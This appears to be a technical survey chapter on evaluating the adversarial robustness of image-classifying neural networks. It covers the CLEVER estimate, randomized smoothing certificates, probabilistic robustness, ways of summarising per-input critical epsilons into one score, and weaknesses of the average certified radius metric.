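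Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound." His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of an ordinary, fragile network. The function rounds each pixel to one of 255 steps, which barely changes the picture. A tiny change to the input has no effect on a flat step, so the gradient is zero at almost every point. The samples then suggest that the margin never changes, and the network gets an excellent score even though it is as fragile as before. CLEVER assumes that the margin has no sudden jumps. Replacing the jumps with steep ramps satisfies this assumption, and the ramps can be made so short that any sample is arbitrarily unlikely to land on one.

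The staircase is an example of gradient masking, which is anything that makes a network's gradients useless without making the network more robust. Gradient masking also defeats many attacks, so CLEVER can fail in the same situations as the attacks it was meant to improve on. Masking can happen by accident, as when numerical rounding turns a tiny gradient into zero. Goodfellow's most practical complaint was that the user gets no warning when this happens.

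Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They intend CLEVER for a network's designers, who know whether it contains a staircase. The designers can run the network with the staircase in place but ignore it when they compute gradients, since its output is almost the same as its input. They tested this on a large image classifier with two gradient-masking steps. The average score against the most likely rival class was 0.142 for the plain network, 0.102 with coarser colours and 0.115 with JPEG compression, so masking no longer inflated the score. They also compute CLEVER from the network's raw scores rather than the probabilities derived from them, which avoids one common source of vanishing gradients.

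The reply answers the staircase objection well, but it only helps users who know about the masking, and Goodfellow had already conceded that those users might get reasonable estimates. It doesn't address the main objection, because the score still depends on extrapolating from samples, and the extrapolation can come out too low. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, also rejected CLEVER as a bound because it is often higher than a known upper bound.

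CLEVER still appears in the literature. Bosman and colleagues describe it as a way to provide formal guarantees, but only the theorem behind it does so, not the computed score. They used a complete verifier for their own measurements. CLEVER is now best treated as a rough estimate for networks too large to verify. Anyone who reports it should also run a strong attack, since one successful attack with a perturbation smaller than the score proves the score wrong.

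### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids the problem by replacing the network with a new classifier that is easier to certify. To classify a picture, the smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of it, runs the original network on each copy and returns the most common answer. The standard deviation of the noise is σ, and p_A is the probability that the network gives the winning answer on a noisy copy. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier's answer can't change within an L2 distance of

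R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. If σ is 0.5 and the network answers "pedestrian" on 90% of noisy copies, then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and R is 0.64. An attacker could change 100 pixels by 16 brightness levels each without changing the smoothed classifier's answer.

The proof considers the worst network that could have produced the same vote. A perturbation δ shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the most harmful network would be one whose boundary between "pedestrian" and everything else is a flat surface at right angles to that shift. Even for this network, the share of votes for "pedestrian" after the shift would be

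Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ)

In the example, a shift of 0.5 reduces the share from 90% to 61%, and a shift of 0.64 reduces it to 50%, at which point another label could overtake "pedestrian". The proof assumes nothing about the network's structure, so it applies to networks of any size.

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to calculate a lower bound on p_A with 99.9% confidence. If this bound is one half or less, the procedure abstains. A certificate therefore has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and unlike with CLEVER, the user knows this limit in advance. The sample size also limits the radius, since R is just under four times σ even if all 100,000 copies get the same answer.

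The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier. The original network may still fail at a tiny perturbation, so a manufacturer who relies on the certificate has to install the smoothed version, which runs the network many times per picture. Noise also lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one of Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifiers was right on 67% of pictures, and both right and certified to a radius of 0.5 on 49%.

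The formula gives the largest radius that p_A alone can justify, but real networks are rarely as bad as the worst case in the proof. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, try to narrow the gap between what smoothing certifies and what attacks achieve. Part of the gap comes from the short formula, which assumes that all the remaining votes go to a single rival. Cohen and colleagues' full formula uses the runner-up's actual probability, p_B:

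R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

If the runner-up gets only 2% of the votes in the example above, the radius rises from 0.64 to 0.83. The full formula requires estimates for many classes at once, which normally makes each estimate more conservative. Delattre and colleagues reduce this effect by grouping unlikely classes together. They also derive a larger radius for networks with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change. This limit is the Lipschitz constant, which CLEVER tries to estimate.

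### What share of perturbations fail?

A critical epsilon depends only on the nearest failure, so a single failing perturbation among trillions of harmless ones is enough to lower it. Webb and colleagues argue that this is too strict for many uses. A network that recognises objects in front of a car will almost certainly fail under some small perturbation, and the manufacturer still has to decide whether to use it. Webb and colleagues propose measuring the probability that a perturbation drawn at random from a stated distribution makes the network fail. The distribution could, for example, give equal weight to every perturbation up to a chosen size.

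Counting failures among random perturbations can miss rare ones: if one perturbation in ten million causes a failure, a million trials will probably find none. Webb and colleagues instead use multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. The method needs a measure of how close each perturbation comes to causing a failure, such as the highest incorrect class's score minus the correct class's score.

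The procedure starts with 10,000 random perturbations and keeps the 10% closest to failure. It copies these until there are 10,000 again, then moves each copy around at random, rejecting any move that would take it further from failure than the 10% cutoff. The new perturbations are a sample from the tenth of the original distribution closest to failure. The procedure repeats these steps until enough perturbations cause failures. If that takes six rounds and 30% of the final set fail, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in 10 million.

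Webb and colleagues tested multilevel splitting on a small network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, using 500 properties that verifiers had already settled. Failures were possible for 172 of the properties and impossible for the other 328. Multilevel splitting classified all 500 correctly, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property and missed the eight rarest kinds of failure, even with ten billion samples. Any failure that either method finds is real, but an estimate of zero doesn't prove that failures are impossible.

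The same input can look bad on one measure and good on the other. An image the size of an MNIST digit has 784 pixels, and the perturbations considered here are all those with an L2 norm of up to 1. If a network fails beyond a flat boundary at a distance of 0.2, its critical epsilon is only 0.2, yet fewer than one in 100 million random perturbations cross the boundary, because a random direction in 784 dimensions almost always runs nearly parallel to it. If a second network is correct up to a distance of 0.9 and wrong everywhere beyond, its critical epsilon is more than four times as large, but practically every random perturbation makes it fail, because almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface.

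Something similar happens in training. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites earlier work in which training on random perturbations made networks more robust to random perturbations but left them with almost no worst-case robustness.

Which measure to use depends mainly on where the perturbations come from. An attacker will look for the nearest failure, however rare, and Webb and colleagues accept that the critical epsilon may matter more in that case. For rain or sensor noise, the share of failing perturbations is more informative, provided the chosen distribution resembles real rain or noise, which a uniform distribution over pixel changes does not.

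Most research still concerns the worst case, according to *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning* (2025), a guide to the probabilistic approach. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues for training networks to withstand most perturbations rather than all, because training against the worst case is overly conservative. However, *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), which compares several definitions of robustness, says that samples cannot be used to verify that the failing share stays below a threshold.

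Sampling cannot verify robustness with certainty, but it can support a claim with a stated level of confidence. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) presents a tool that does this without access to a network's internals. Efficiency matters because the standard approach would take more than 55 million samples to decide whether the failing share is below 10%, to within 0.1 percentage points and with 99% confidence.

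Baluta and colleagues also searched for the largest perturbation size at which the failing share stays negligible, and found that this size correlates strongly with the sizes that attacks need. The two measures may therefore often rank networks alike, despite the extreme cases above. Where they disagree, the network with the smaller failing share is the better choice for randomized smoothing, because smoothing takes a vote and rare failures can't change the result.

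### Robust but wrong

A network's answer can stay the same around an input and still be wrong. *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (2024) calls a network adversarially robust around an input if its answer stays the same, and robustly correct if that answer is also right. On a test set with 10 dogs among 100 pictures, a classifier that always answers "dog" is adversarially robust on all 100 pictures and robustly correct on 10.

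The critical epsilon refers to the correct class, but this does not solve the problem, because Bosman and colleagues measure it only for images that the network classifies correctly. Under that rule, only the 10 dogs would count, and the dog classifier would have an unlimited critical epsilon on every one of them. Reports of critical epsilons therefore need to include the network's ordinary accuracy.

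Even robust correctness assumes that the right answer stays the same throughout the permitted region. *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (Afzal, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) shows a handwritten 0 that a verifier altered until the network classified it as a 6. The altered digit looks like a 6, so a human expert might not call that classification an error.

To find out how common such cases are, Afzal and colleagues used nine other classifiers in place of an expert and accepted any label that at least three of them chose. For one MNIST network, this meant accepting the network's label in 48 of the verifier's 695 counterexamples, or 6.9%. When the researchers checked the pictures themselves, the number rose to 79, or 11.4%. (The paper gives 12.86%, which does not match its own counts.) For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the number rose from 12 to 35 of 615 counterexamples,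 or 5.7%. These percentages are rough because they depend on the researchers' own judgement of what a blurry digit resembles.

Afzal and colleagues then set the verifier to accept any label that the other classifiers considered reasonable for the original image. This barely changed the overall result for the MNIST network, which passed on 307 of 993 images instead of 294. In most of the excused cases, the verifier could find another perturbation that produced a plainly wrong answer. The effect on the critical epsilon of a single image could be larger, because a sloppy 0 that is already close to a 6 has a small critical epsilon even if the network reads digits as well as a person does.

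## Turning results on many inputs into one number

A critical epsilon describes one input, but a test set contains hundreds or thousands. To get one figure for the whole network, an engineer has to combine the critical epsilons, and the common ways of doing this can rank two networks in opposite orders. Suppose two networks classify the same ten inputs correctly. Network A has a critical epsilon of 0.01 on two inputs and 0.10 on the other eight. Network B has a critical epsilon of 0.05 on all ten.

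### The common summaries

The most common summary is robust accuracy. If ε* is an input's critical epsilon and n is the number of test inputs,

robust accuracy at ε = (inputs with ε* ≥ ε) / n

At ε = 0.04, network A has a robust accuracy of 80% and network B has 100%. At ε = 0.08, A stays at 80% but B falls to 0%. Which network looks better therefore depends on ε, which the evaluator has to choose beforehand. Robust accuracy is also the summary that needs the least computation, because a verifier answers only one query per input, whereas a binary search requires several. Kielhöfer, Bosman and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Margin*, found that the literature also calls this quantity astuteness, adversarial accuracy and certified accuracy.

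The mean critical epsilon needs no threshold:

mean critical epsilon = (1/n) · Σ ε*(x)

A's mean is 0.082 and B's is 0.05, although A fails on two inputs out of ten at perturbations that B withstands easily. Large values can make up for small ones. Raising one of A's robust inputs from 0.10 to 0.20 would increase the mean by 0.01, exactly as much as raising both fragile inputs from 0.01 to 0.06. (The next section covers a mean of certified radii, which has a more specific problem.)

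Bastani, Vytiniotis and colleagues (2016), in *Measuring Neural Net Robustness with Constraints*, proposed a pair of numbers, one for how often a network fails and one for how badly:

adversarial frequency at ε = (inputs with ε* ≤ ε) / n

adversarial severity at ε = mean of ε* over the inputs with ε* ≤ ε

Apart from inputs that lie exactly at ε, the frequency is one minus the robust accuracy. A small severity value is bad because it means tiny perturbations are enough to cause the failures. At ε = 0.08, A has a frequency of 20% and a severity of 0.01, while B has a frequency of 100% and a severity of 0.05. A fails on fewer inputs, but much smaller perturbations are enough to cause its failures. At ε = 0.04, B has no failures, so its severity is undefined.

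Bastani and colleagues consider frequency the more important number and use severity to separate networks with similar frequencies. This is sensible because severity can get worse when a network improves. Take a network with critical epsilons of 0.01 on two inputs and 0.07 on eight. Its severity at ε = 0.08 is 0.058. If the eight inputs improve to 0.10, they no longer count as failures, the network becomes identical to A, and its severity worsens to 0.01. It is also useful to check which formula a paper uses, since *Metrics and methods for robustness evaluation of neural networks with generative models* (2020) calls the plain mean "adversarial severity".

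Kielhöfer and colleagues propose a low quantile, which they call the robustness margin. The engineer chooses a tolerable share of failures σ, often 5%, and then

robustness margin = the largest ε for which at most a share σ of the inputs have ε* < ε

The margin at σ = 5% is 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B. With fewer than 20 inputs, one failure is more than 5% of them, so the margin equals the minimum.

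The minimum is the smallest critical epsilon in the test set, 0.01 for A and 0.05 for B. It supports the strictest claim, that no perturbation up to this size changes the answer on any tested input. But it depends on a single input, and adding inputs can lower it but never raise it. One of the MNIST networks that Bosman and colleagues measured had a minimum of 0.001 on about 100 training images and 0.011 on about 100 test images, although the two means were close (0.072 and 0.067).

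| Summary | A | B | Better network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 0.04 | 80% | 100% | B |
| Robust accuracy at 0.08 | 80% | 0% | A |
| Mean critical epsilon | 0.082 | 0.05 | A |
| Adversarial severity at 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 | B |
| Robustness margin at 5% | 0.01 | 0.05 | B |
| Minimum | 0.01 | 0.05 | B |

### Robustness curves

A robustness curve shows the result at every perturbation size instead of just one. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) plots the share of inputs that fail at each size. Plotting robust accuracy instead turns the curve upside down, so that higher is better. Plotted this way, A stays at 100% up to 0.01, then at 80% up to 0.10, and then drops to zero. B stays at 100% up to 0.05 and then drops to zero. The robustness distribution of Bosman and colleagues contains the same information,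 because it gives the share of inputs whose critical epsilon lies below each size.

This curve gives most of the summaries above. Robust accuracy is its height at one perturbation size. The minimum is the size at which it first drops below 100%, and the robustness margin is the size at which it falls below 1 − σ. The mean is the area under the curve, because each input adds 1/n to the height from zero up to its critical epsilon. For A, the area is 0.01 × 100% + 0.09 × 80% = 0.082.

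Risse and colleagues argue that no single point on the curve is enough to compare two networks, and they prove that a few points aren't enough either. For any two finite sets of perturbation sizes with no size in common, they can construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every size in one set and the second at every size in the other. All the inputs lie on a line, with one class on the left, the other on the right and a wide gap between them. The first classifier puts its boundary at the left end of the gap and the second at the right end. The inputs on the left then determine where the first classifier's curve steps down, and the inputs on the right determine where the second's does, so the two curves can cross any number of times.

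Real data may not cause such severe problems, so Risse and colleagues also compared five networks with the same architecture, trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways. The table shows the networks' robust accuracy under the L∞ norm, converted from their error rates.

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training (on attacked images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
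| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margin regularisation with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularisation for several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at a perturbation size of 1/255, third at 4/255 and fourth at 8/255. It is last at 8/255 by only one percentage point, but the fall from first to third is substantial. All three sizes are within the normal range for CIFAR-10 papers, so a researcher could have chosen any of them without raising suspicion. The figures come from attacks rather than a verifier, so the true robust accuracies may be lower.

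Papers seldom reported results at enough perturbation sizes to show such reversals. Risse and colleagues looked at 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three large conferences in 2019 and 2020. Twelve reported results at a single perturbation size, five at a few sizes, and five over a wide range. Three of the last five analysed randomized smoothing, which produces a separate radius for each input anyway.

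A curve can also show that a network has been tuned to the perturbation size used in the test. Risse and colleagues plotted curves for networks trained to withstand perturbations of 0.1 on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. Both curves change slope at about 0.1. Risse and colleagues suggest that training may have moved the decision boundaries just beyond that distance from the inputs. Such a network would score well on robust accuracy at 0.1 even if it failed on many of the same inputs at 0.11.

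An engineer can't learn from the curve which perturbation sizes matter, but can use the data to rule some out. Among 10,000 pictures of German traffic signs, Risse and colleagues found two pictures of different signs that differ by at most 0.07 at any pixel. The picture halfway between them is within 0.035 of both. A network can give that picture only one answer, so at most one of the originals can have a critical epsilon of 0.035 or more. No network could therefore satisfy a threshold of 0.3 on all the traffic signs. That threshold is reasonable for MNIST, where the closest pair of different digits is 0.88 apart.

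### When the choice of summary cannot matter

Sometimes one network is better whichever summary the engineer picks. Suppose that an engineer measures networks C and D on the same n inputs, and that C's curve is nowhere below D's. Then C scores at least as high as D on every summary that meets two conditions:

- The summary depends only on the list of critical epsilons, and not on which input each one belongs to.
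- Raising any critical epsilon never lowers the summary.

To prove this, let c₁ ≤ … ≤ cₙ be the sorted critical epsilons of C, and d₁ ≤ … ≤ dₙ those of D. At a perturbation of size dₖ, D is still correct on the inputs in positions k to n, which is at least n − k + 1 inputs. C's curve is never below D's, so C is also correct on at least n − k + 1 inputs. If cₖ were smaller than dₖ, C would have failed on its first k inputs and could be correct on at most n − k. So cₖ is at least dₖ for every k. We can therefore turn D's sorted list into C's by raising its values one at a time. By the second condition, this never lowers the summary, so C's score is at least as high as D's.

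Robust accuracy, the mean, the robustness margin and the minimum all meet both conditions. When one network's curve dominates another's, any of these scores may rate the two networks equal, but no two can rank them in opposite orders. Adversarial severity violates the second condition, as we saw with the network that was improved to become A. A score violates the first condition if it gives some inputs more weight than others, for example because they are more common in use.

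If the curves cross, C has the higher robust accuracy at some perturbation sizes and D at others, so the choice of size determines which ranks higher. The other summaries can also rank either one higher, as they do for A and B.

Both situations occur among the 12 MNIST networks. The network relu_4_1024 was more robust than nn at every perturbation size, so an engineer choosing between them could use any of the four summaries. Whether relu_4_1024 was more robust than net depended on the perturbation size. On the training images, net had a robust accuracy of 100% at size 0.012, compared with 93% for relu_4_1024, but at 0.04 net had 49% and relu_4_1024 had 66%.

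Bosman, Münz and colleagues (2024), in *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions*, later measured the same two networks on about ten times as many images. At a perturbation size of 0.012, net's lead shrank to 94.8% against 93.9%. At 0.04, relu_4_1024 led by 71.9% to 40.4%. The curves still cross, but net's advantage at small perturbations now looks too small to matter much.

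### The shape of the distribution

If critical epsilons always followed a known type of distribution, a few parameters would describe the whole curve. Bosman and colleagues found some evidence for this when they compared the distribution for each of 12 networks with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the values are normally distributed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is based on the largest vertical gap between two cumulative distributions, showed no significant departure for 11 of the 12. If the distribution is log-normal and the logarithms have mean m and standard deviation s, the 5% robustness margin is e^(m − 1.645s), and m and s also determine every other summary.

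Finding no departure from a log-normal distribution in a test on about 100 images is only weak evidence that the distribution is log-normal. When Bosman and colleagues used 400 images for five of the networks, the test rejected the log-normal distribution. They attribute this to the test being too strict for large samples, particularly because their critical epsilons lie on a grid of fixed sizes. The grid may well contribute, but the simpler explanation is that the distributions are only roughly log-normal and more data reveal the difference. A rough fit is good enough for describing typical inputs, but it is riskier for estimating a low quantile, which depends on the few most fragile inputs.

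Bosman and colleagues also report that the results for most adversarially trained networks do not follow a log-normal distribution. The pattern is clearest on MNIST, where seven of eight such networks failed the log-normality test on test images, although two conventionally trained convolutional networks failed it too. The pattern was nearly reversed for fully connected networks that read traffic signs, where both conventionally trained networks failed and three of the four adversarially trained ones passed.

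Nobody has established the cause. Training against perturbations of a fixed size could make critical epsilons cluster just above that size. The resulting distribution would not look log-normal, and it would fit the change of slope that Risse and colleagues saw. Measurement problems may also distort the distribution. For one adversarially trained convolutional MNIST network, the verifier left an average gap of about 0.05 between the largest perturbation it could prove harmless and the smallest it could show to be harmful. But such gaps can hardly explain the results for the adversarially trained fully connected MNIST networks, where the average gap was only 0.003.

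### How many inputs the robustness margin needs

Kielhöfer and colleagues accept that a full distribution is more informative than a single representative value, but argue that the single value is often preferable because it makes networks easier to compare, makes results easier to interpret, and gives an automated search for better network designs a way to rank them. They also think that σ is easier to choose than ε. Few engineers know what a pixel change of 0.04 means for their product, but many already work with an acceptable defect rate.

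This is a good argument for the margin over robust accuracy, but the margin is itself a perturbation size, so an expert still has to judge whether 0.03 is enough. The ranking can also depend on σ, as Kielhöfer and colleagues acknowledge. B has the larger margin for any σ below 20%, and A does from 20% up to just under 100%. On real networks, they found that net and relu_4_1024 have equal margins at σ = 5%, even though the two networks' mean critical epsilons on the training images were 0.042 and 0.073.

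Two estimators give a confidence interval for the margin. The non-parametric estimator assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. It sorts the measured critical epsilons and uses the binomial distribution to pick two of them as the ends of the interval. With 200 inputs and σ = 5%, we expect about ten critical epsilons to fall below the true margin, and the 95% interval runs from the fifth smallest value to the seventeenth. The parametric estimator assumes a log-normal distribution and calculates the interval from the mean and standard deviation of the logarithms. It needs fewer inputs because it uses all of them rather than mainly the fragile ones.

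To test the estimators, Kielhöfer and colleagues computed critical epsilons for up to 1,000 images on each of three MNIST networks. They then drew 1,000 random samples of each size, from 10 to 850 values, and checked how often the intervals showed which network had the larger margin. The parametric estimator was reliable with about 100 inputs and the non-parametric one with about 200. Each image takes almost two hours to compute, so the parametric estimator needs about a week less computing per network. When the samples were too small, both estimators usually produced overlapping intervals instead of indicating the wrong network.

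With fewer than 20 inputs, the non-parametric estimator became unreliable and sometimes ranked one of the two tied networks above the other. This is because even with 20 inputs, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that none of them lies below the true 5% margin, in which case an interval starting at the smallest measured value misses it.

The figures of 100 and 200 are only a starting point. They come from two pairs of networks with different margins and one tied pair, all at σ = 5%, and networks with closer margins would need more inputs. The parametric estimator was accurate even for the one network that had failed the log-normal test. But all three networks were conventionally trained, so the non-parametric estimator is safer for an adversarially trained network.

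### Inputs that the network already gets wrong

A and B classified all ten inputs correctly, which real networks rarely do. Researchers treat mistakes in at least three ways. Risse and colleagues count a misclassified input as a failure at every perturbation size. *Towards an intrinsic definition of robustness for a classifier* (Giraudon, Gripon and colleagues, 2020) does the same by giving it a critical epsilon of zero. Bosman and colleagues leave misclassified inputs out of the distribution, as do Kielhöfer and colleagues. Bastani and colleagues require only that the answer stay the same, so an input with a stable wrong answer counts as robust under their definition.

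Leaving misclassified inputs out of a summary can make a worse network look better. Suppose A gets worse and misclassifies its two fragile inputs even without a perturbation. Only its eight robust inputs are then counted, so its mean rises from 0.082 to 0.10 and its minimum from 0.01 to 0.10. A now ties with B on robust accuracy at 0.04 and beats B on every other summary in the table that is still defined for both, although A is less accurate than before and no more robust on any input.

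Leaving misclassified images out of the mean can make a network look more robust. Bosman and colleagues trained the network relu_4_1024 adversarially with two methods, one based on the single-step attack FGSM and the other on PGD, which takes many small steps. The mean critical epsilon on test images was 0.290 for the PGD version and 0.223 for the FGSM version. These means cover only correctly classified images, and the PGD version classified 77 of the 100 images correctly, while the FGSM version classified all 100. If misclassified images count as zero, both means are 0.223.

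Counting mistakes as zero is the better default for comparing networks because it keeps the test set the same. But the minimum is then zero for any network that makes even one mistake, and the 5% margin is zero for any network with an error rate above 5%. Reporting accuracy next to a score for the correctly classified inputs avoids this, as long as readers look at both.

### Differences between classes

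A summary over the whole test set can hide a class on which the network is fragile. *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* (2025) reports an adversarially trained network whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.9% for ships and 21.2% for cats. The training data contained the same number of pictures of each class, so a shortage of cats can't explain the gap. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes a way to measure such gaps without running attacks, credits Benz and colleagues with first documenting them in 2021, when the team found differences of more than 30 percentage points.

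Ordinary accuracy may not show that a network is more robust on some classes than on others. An MNIST network called net recognises between 96.8% and 99.0% of the test images of each digit, but Bosman, Münz and colleagues found significant differences between its robustness distributions for many of the digits. They also found that one network can be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different one.

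The dominance rule doesn't prevent this problem, because it doesn't depend on which input has which critical epsilon. Suppose A's two fragile inputs are the only pedestrians in the test set and the other eight are vehicles. A second network has a critical epsilon of 0.01 on two of the vehicles and 0.09 on everything else, including both pedestrians. A's curve is nowhere below the second network's, so A does at least as well on all four summaries that obey the rule, even though the second network withstands perturbations nine times as large on pedestrians.

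An engineer can calculate robust accuracy separately for each class, which Bosman, Münz and colleagues call robust recall, and report the lowest value alongside the average. Which wrong answer a perturbation produces can also matter. Mistaking a 130 km/h sign for a stop sign is much worse than mistaking it for a 120 km/h sign. Bosman, Münz and colleagues therefore ran a verifier on images of the digit 9 to find how large a perturbation must be to produce each wrong digit. The required sizes differed significantly between most of the wrong digits and between networks. This analysis takes far more computation because the verifier has to search separately for every wrong class.

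### Easy and hard inputs

Two test sets can give the same network different scores merely because one contains harder inputs. Giraudon and colleagues object to both the mean and the minimum for this reason. Some inputs lie close to the boundary between two classes, and even an ideal classifier would have small critical epsilons on them. They want a score that doesn't depend on how many such inputs the test set happens to contain, so they divide each critical epsilon by a measure of how easy the input is. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, their formula amounts to

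difficulty-weighted score = (1/n) · Σ ε*(x) / log(p(x) / (1 − p(x)))

A picture that the network classifies with high confidence needs a larger critical epsilon than an uncertain picture to contribute the same amount. The idea comes from two-class logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum of the pixels, adds a constant and chooses the class by the sign of the result z. For a correctly classified input, log(p / (1 − p)) equals |z|, and the L2 distance to the boundary is |z| divided by the norm of the weights. Every correctly classified input therefore contributes the same amount, one divided by that norm, so it doesn't matter which of them are in the test set.

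For neural networks, the relation holds only approximately. Giraudon and colleagues took 100 test images for each of two networks and split them into the 50 easiest and the 50 hardest. The mean was about 2.2 times as high on the easy half as on the hard half for an MNIST network, and about 2.6 times for a CIFAR-10 network. The difficulty-weighted scores of the two halves differed only by factors of about 1.2 and 1.3, so the weighted score was more stable than the mean, although the test was small. Giraudon and colleagues also estimated the distances by trying up to 5,000 random directions, which usually misses the nearest failure, so the results may not hold for true critical epsilons.

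A more serious weakness is that the formula depends on the network's confidence as well as its robustness. Doubling the weights and constant of a logistic regression doesn't change its predictions or its critical epsilons, but it makes the classifier more confident and halves the score. Two classifiers that make the same predictions under every perturbation can therefore get different scores. With more than two classes, the correct class can also have the highest probability and still be below one half. The logarithm is then negative, so a larger critical epsilon lowers the score.

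Giving each image one difficulty rating for all networks would avoid both problems, but networks agree only partly on which images are hard. Bosman and colleagues ranked the images by critical epsilon for each of their 12 MNIST networks. The average correlation between two networks' rankings was 0.55 on training images and 0.39 on test images, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

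## What the average certified radius rewards

Randomized smoothing gives each input a certified radius, and the usual way to summarise these radii is to average them. The resulting score, the average certified radius or ACR, is the best-documented case of one robustness number steering a research field. Sun, Mao, Müller and Vechev criticised it at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, and then used its weakness to set a record. The score is

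ACR = (1/n) · Σ R(x)

where R(x) is σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A) if the smoothed classifier is right about x, and zero if it is wrong. As before, σ is the standard deviation of the noise. In this section, p_A is the probability that the network classifies a noisy copy of x correctly.

*MACER* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the average certified radius (ACR) alongside a method for training networks that perform well when smoothed. Researchers already reported certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that a smoothed classifier gets right and certifies to a given radius. But when this share is plotted against the radius, the curves of two classifiers often cross. With σ = 0.25 on CIFAR-10, MACER's certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 59%, against 57% for an adversarially trained rival, but at 0.75 it was 43% against 47%. Zhai and colleagues wanted a single number that would settle such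 cases. The ACR is the area under the curve, and MACER scored higher on it, by 0.556 to 0.538.

The ACR seemed a reasonable choice because it counts mistakes as zero and obeys the dominance rule from the previous section. It can therefore mislead only when the curves cross, but that is when Zhai and colleagues needed it. MACER also trains networks to have larger certified radii, so the ACR measured almost exactly what the method was built to increase.

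### A constant classifier with an unlimited score

Sun and colleagues prove that a classifier that always gives the same answer can reach an arbitrarily large ACR if the evaluator tests enough noisy copies of each input. With K classes, the most common class makes up at least 1/K of the test set. A classifier that always predicts this class is right on all of those inputs, and it gives every noisy copy the same label, so p_A is exactly 1.

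The certificate uses only a lower bound on p_A. If all N copies get the same vote and α is the permitted chance of error, this bound is α^(1/N). It approaches 1 as N grows, and Φ⁻¹ grows without limit as its argument approaches 1. Therefore

ACR ≥ (σ/K) · Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N))

and the right-hand side exceeds any target M once N is larger than log α / log Φ(MK/σ). (The paper prints this fraction upside down.)

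Every certificate in this proof is true, because the constant classifier, like the earlier one that always answers "dog", has an unlimited radius on the inputs it gets right. The problem is that averaging the radii lets an unlimited radius on some inputs make up for wrong answers on all the others.

A small example shows how the ranking can depend on N. The test set has two equally common classes, σ is 1 and α is 0.001. One classifier always predicts the same class, so it is wrong on half the inputs. The other is right on every input, with a p_A of 0.9.

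| Noisy copies per input | ACR, constant classifier | ACR, p_A = 0.9 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

The constant classifier scores higher with 50 copies, lower with 100, and higher again with 200 or more. With 50 copies, a unanimous vote supports a lower bound of 0.87, while a vote of 45 to 5 supports only about 0.71. More copies raise both bounds, and for a while the second classifier's score rises faster. But its radius can never exceed Φ⁻¹(0.9), or 1.28, while the constant classifier's radius can grow without limit. With the usual 100,000 copies, the constant classifier scores about 1.9 and the second classifier less than 1.3.

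Evaluators use different numbers of copies because the test takes a lot of computing time. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, put the time needed to certify 50,000 ImageNet pictures with 100,000 copies each at over 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. Some recent papers use 10,000 copies instead. That lowers the largest possible radius by 16%, from 3.8σ to 3.2σ, but lowers the radius of an input with a p_A of 0.9 by only about 3%. ACRs from different papers are therefore comparable only if N and α match.

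Despite the theorem, a constant classifier is not going to win a benchmark in practice. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so with 100,000 copies of each picture and σ = 1, a constant classifier would score only 0.38. Ordinary training reaches 0.534, and the constant classifier would need about 150 million copies of each picture to match that. The more practical problem is how the ACR treats two networks that both work.

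### Easy inputs and hard inputs

Sun and colleagues call an input easy if its p_A is high and hard if it is low. With σ = 1 and 100,000 copies, making a reliable answer slightly more reliable by raising p_A from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from 2.3 to 3.0. Turning a wrong answer into a right one by raising p_A from 0 to 0.76 adds about the same amount.

The slope of the radius shows how quickly this imbalance grows:

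dR/dp_A = σ · √(2π) · exp(R² / 2σ²)

Just above a p_A of 0.5 the slope is about 2.5σ, at 0.99 it is about 37σ, and at 0.9999 it is about 2,500σ. A tiny increase in p_A is therefore worth a thousand times as much on the easiest inputs as on those the classifier barely gets right. (The paper describes the slope near 0.5 as close to zero, but it only drops to zero below 0.5.)

The standard certificate gives no radius when p_A is below 0.5, so raising p_A from 0.1 to 0.4 adds nothing to the ACR. Delattre and colleagues point out that the full formula, which also uses the runner-up's probability, can certify some of these inputs. If the right class gets 40% of the votes and no other class gets more than 20%, the radius is 0.29σ. Most evaluations use the standard certificate, which leaves such inputs at zero.

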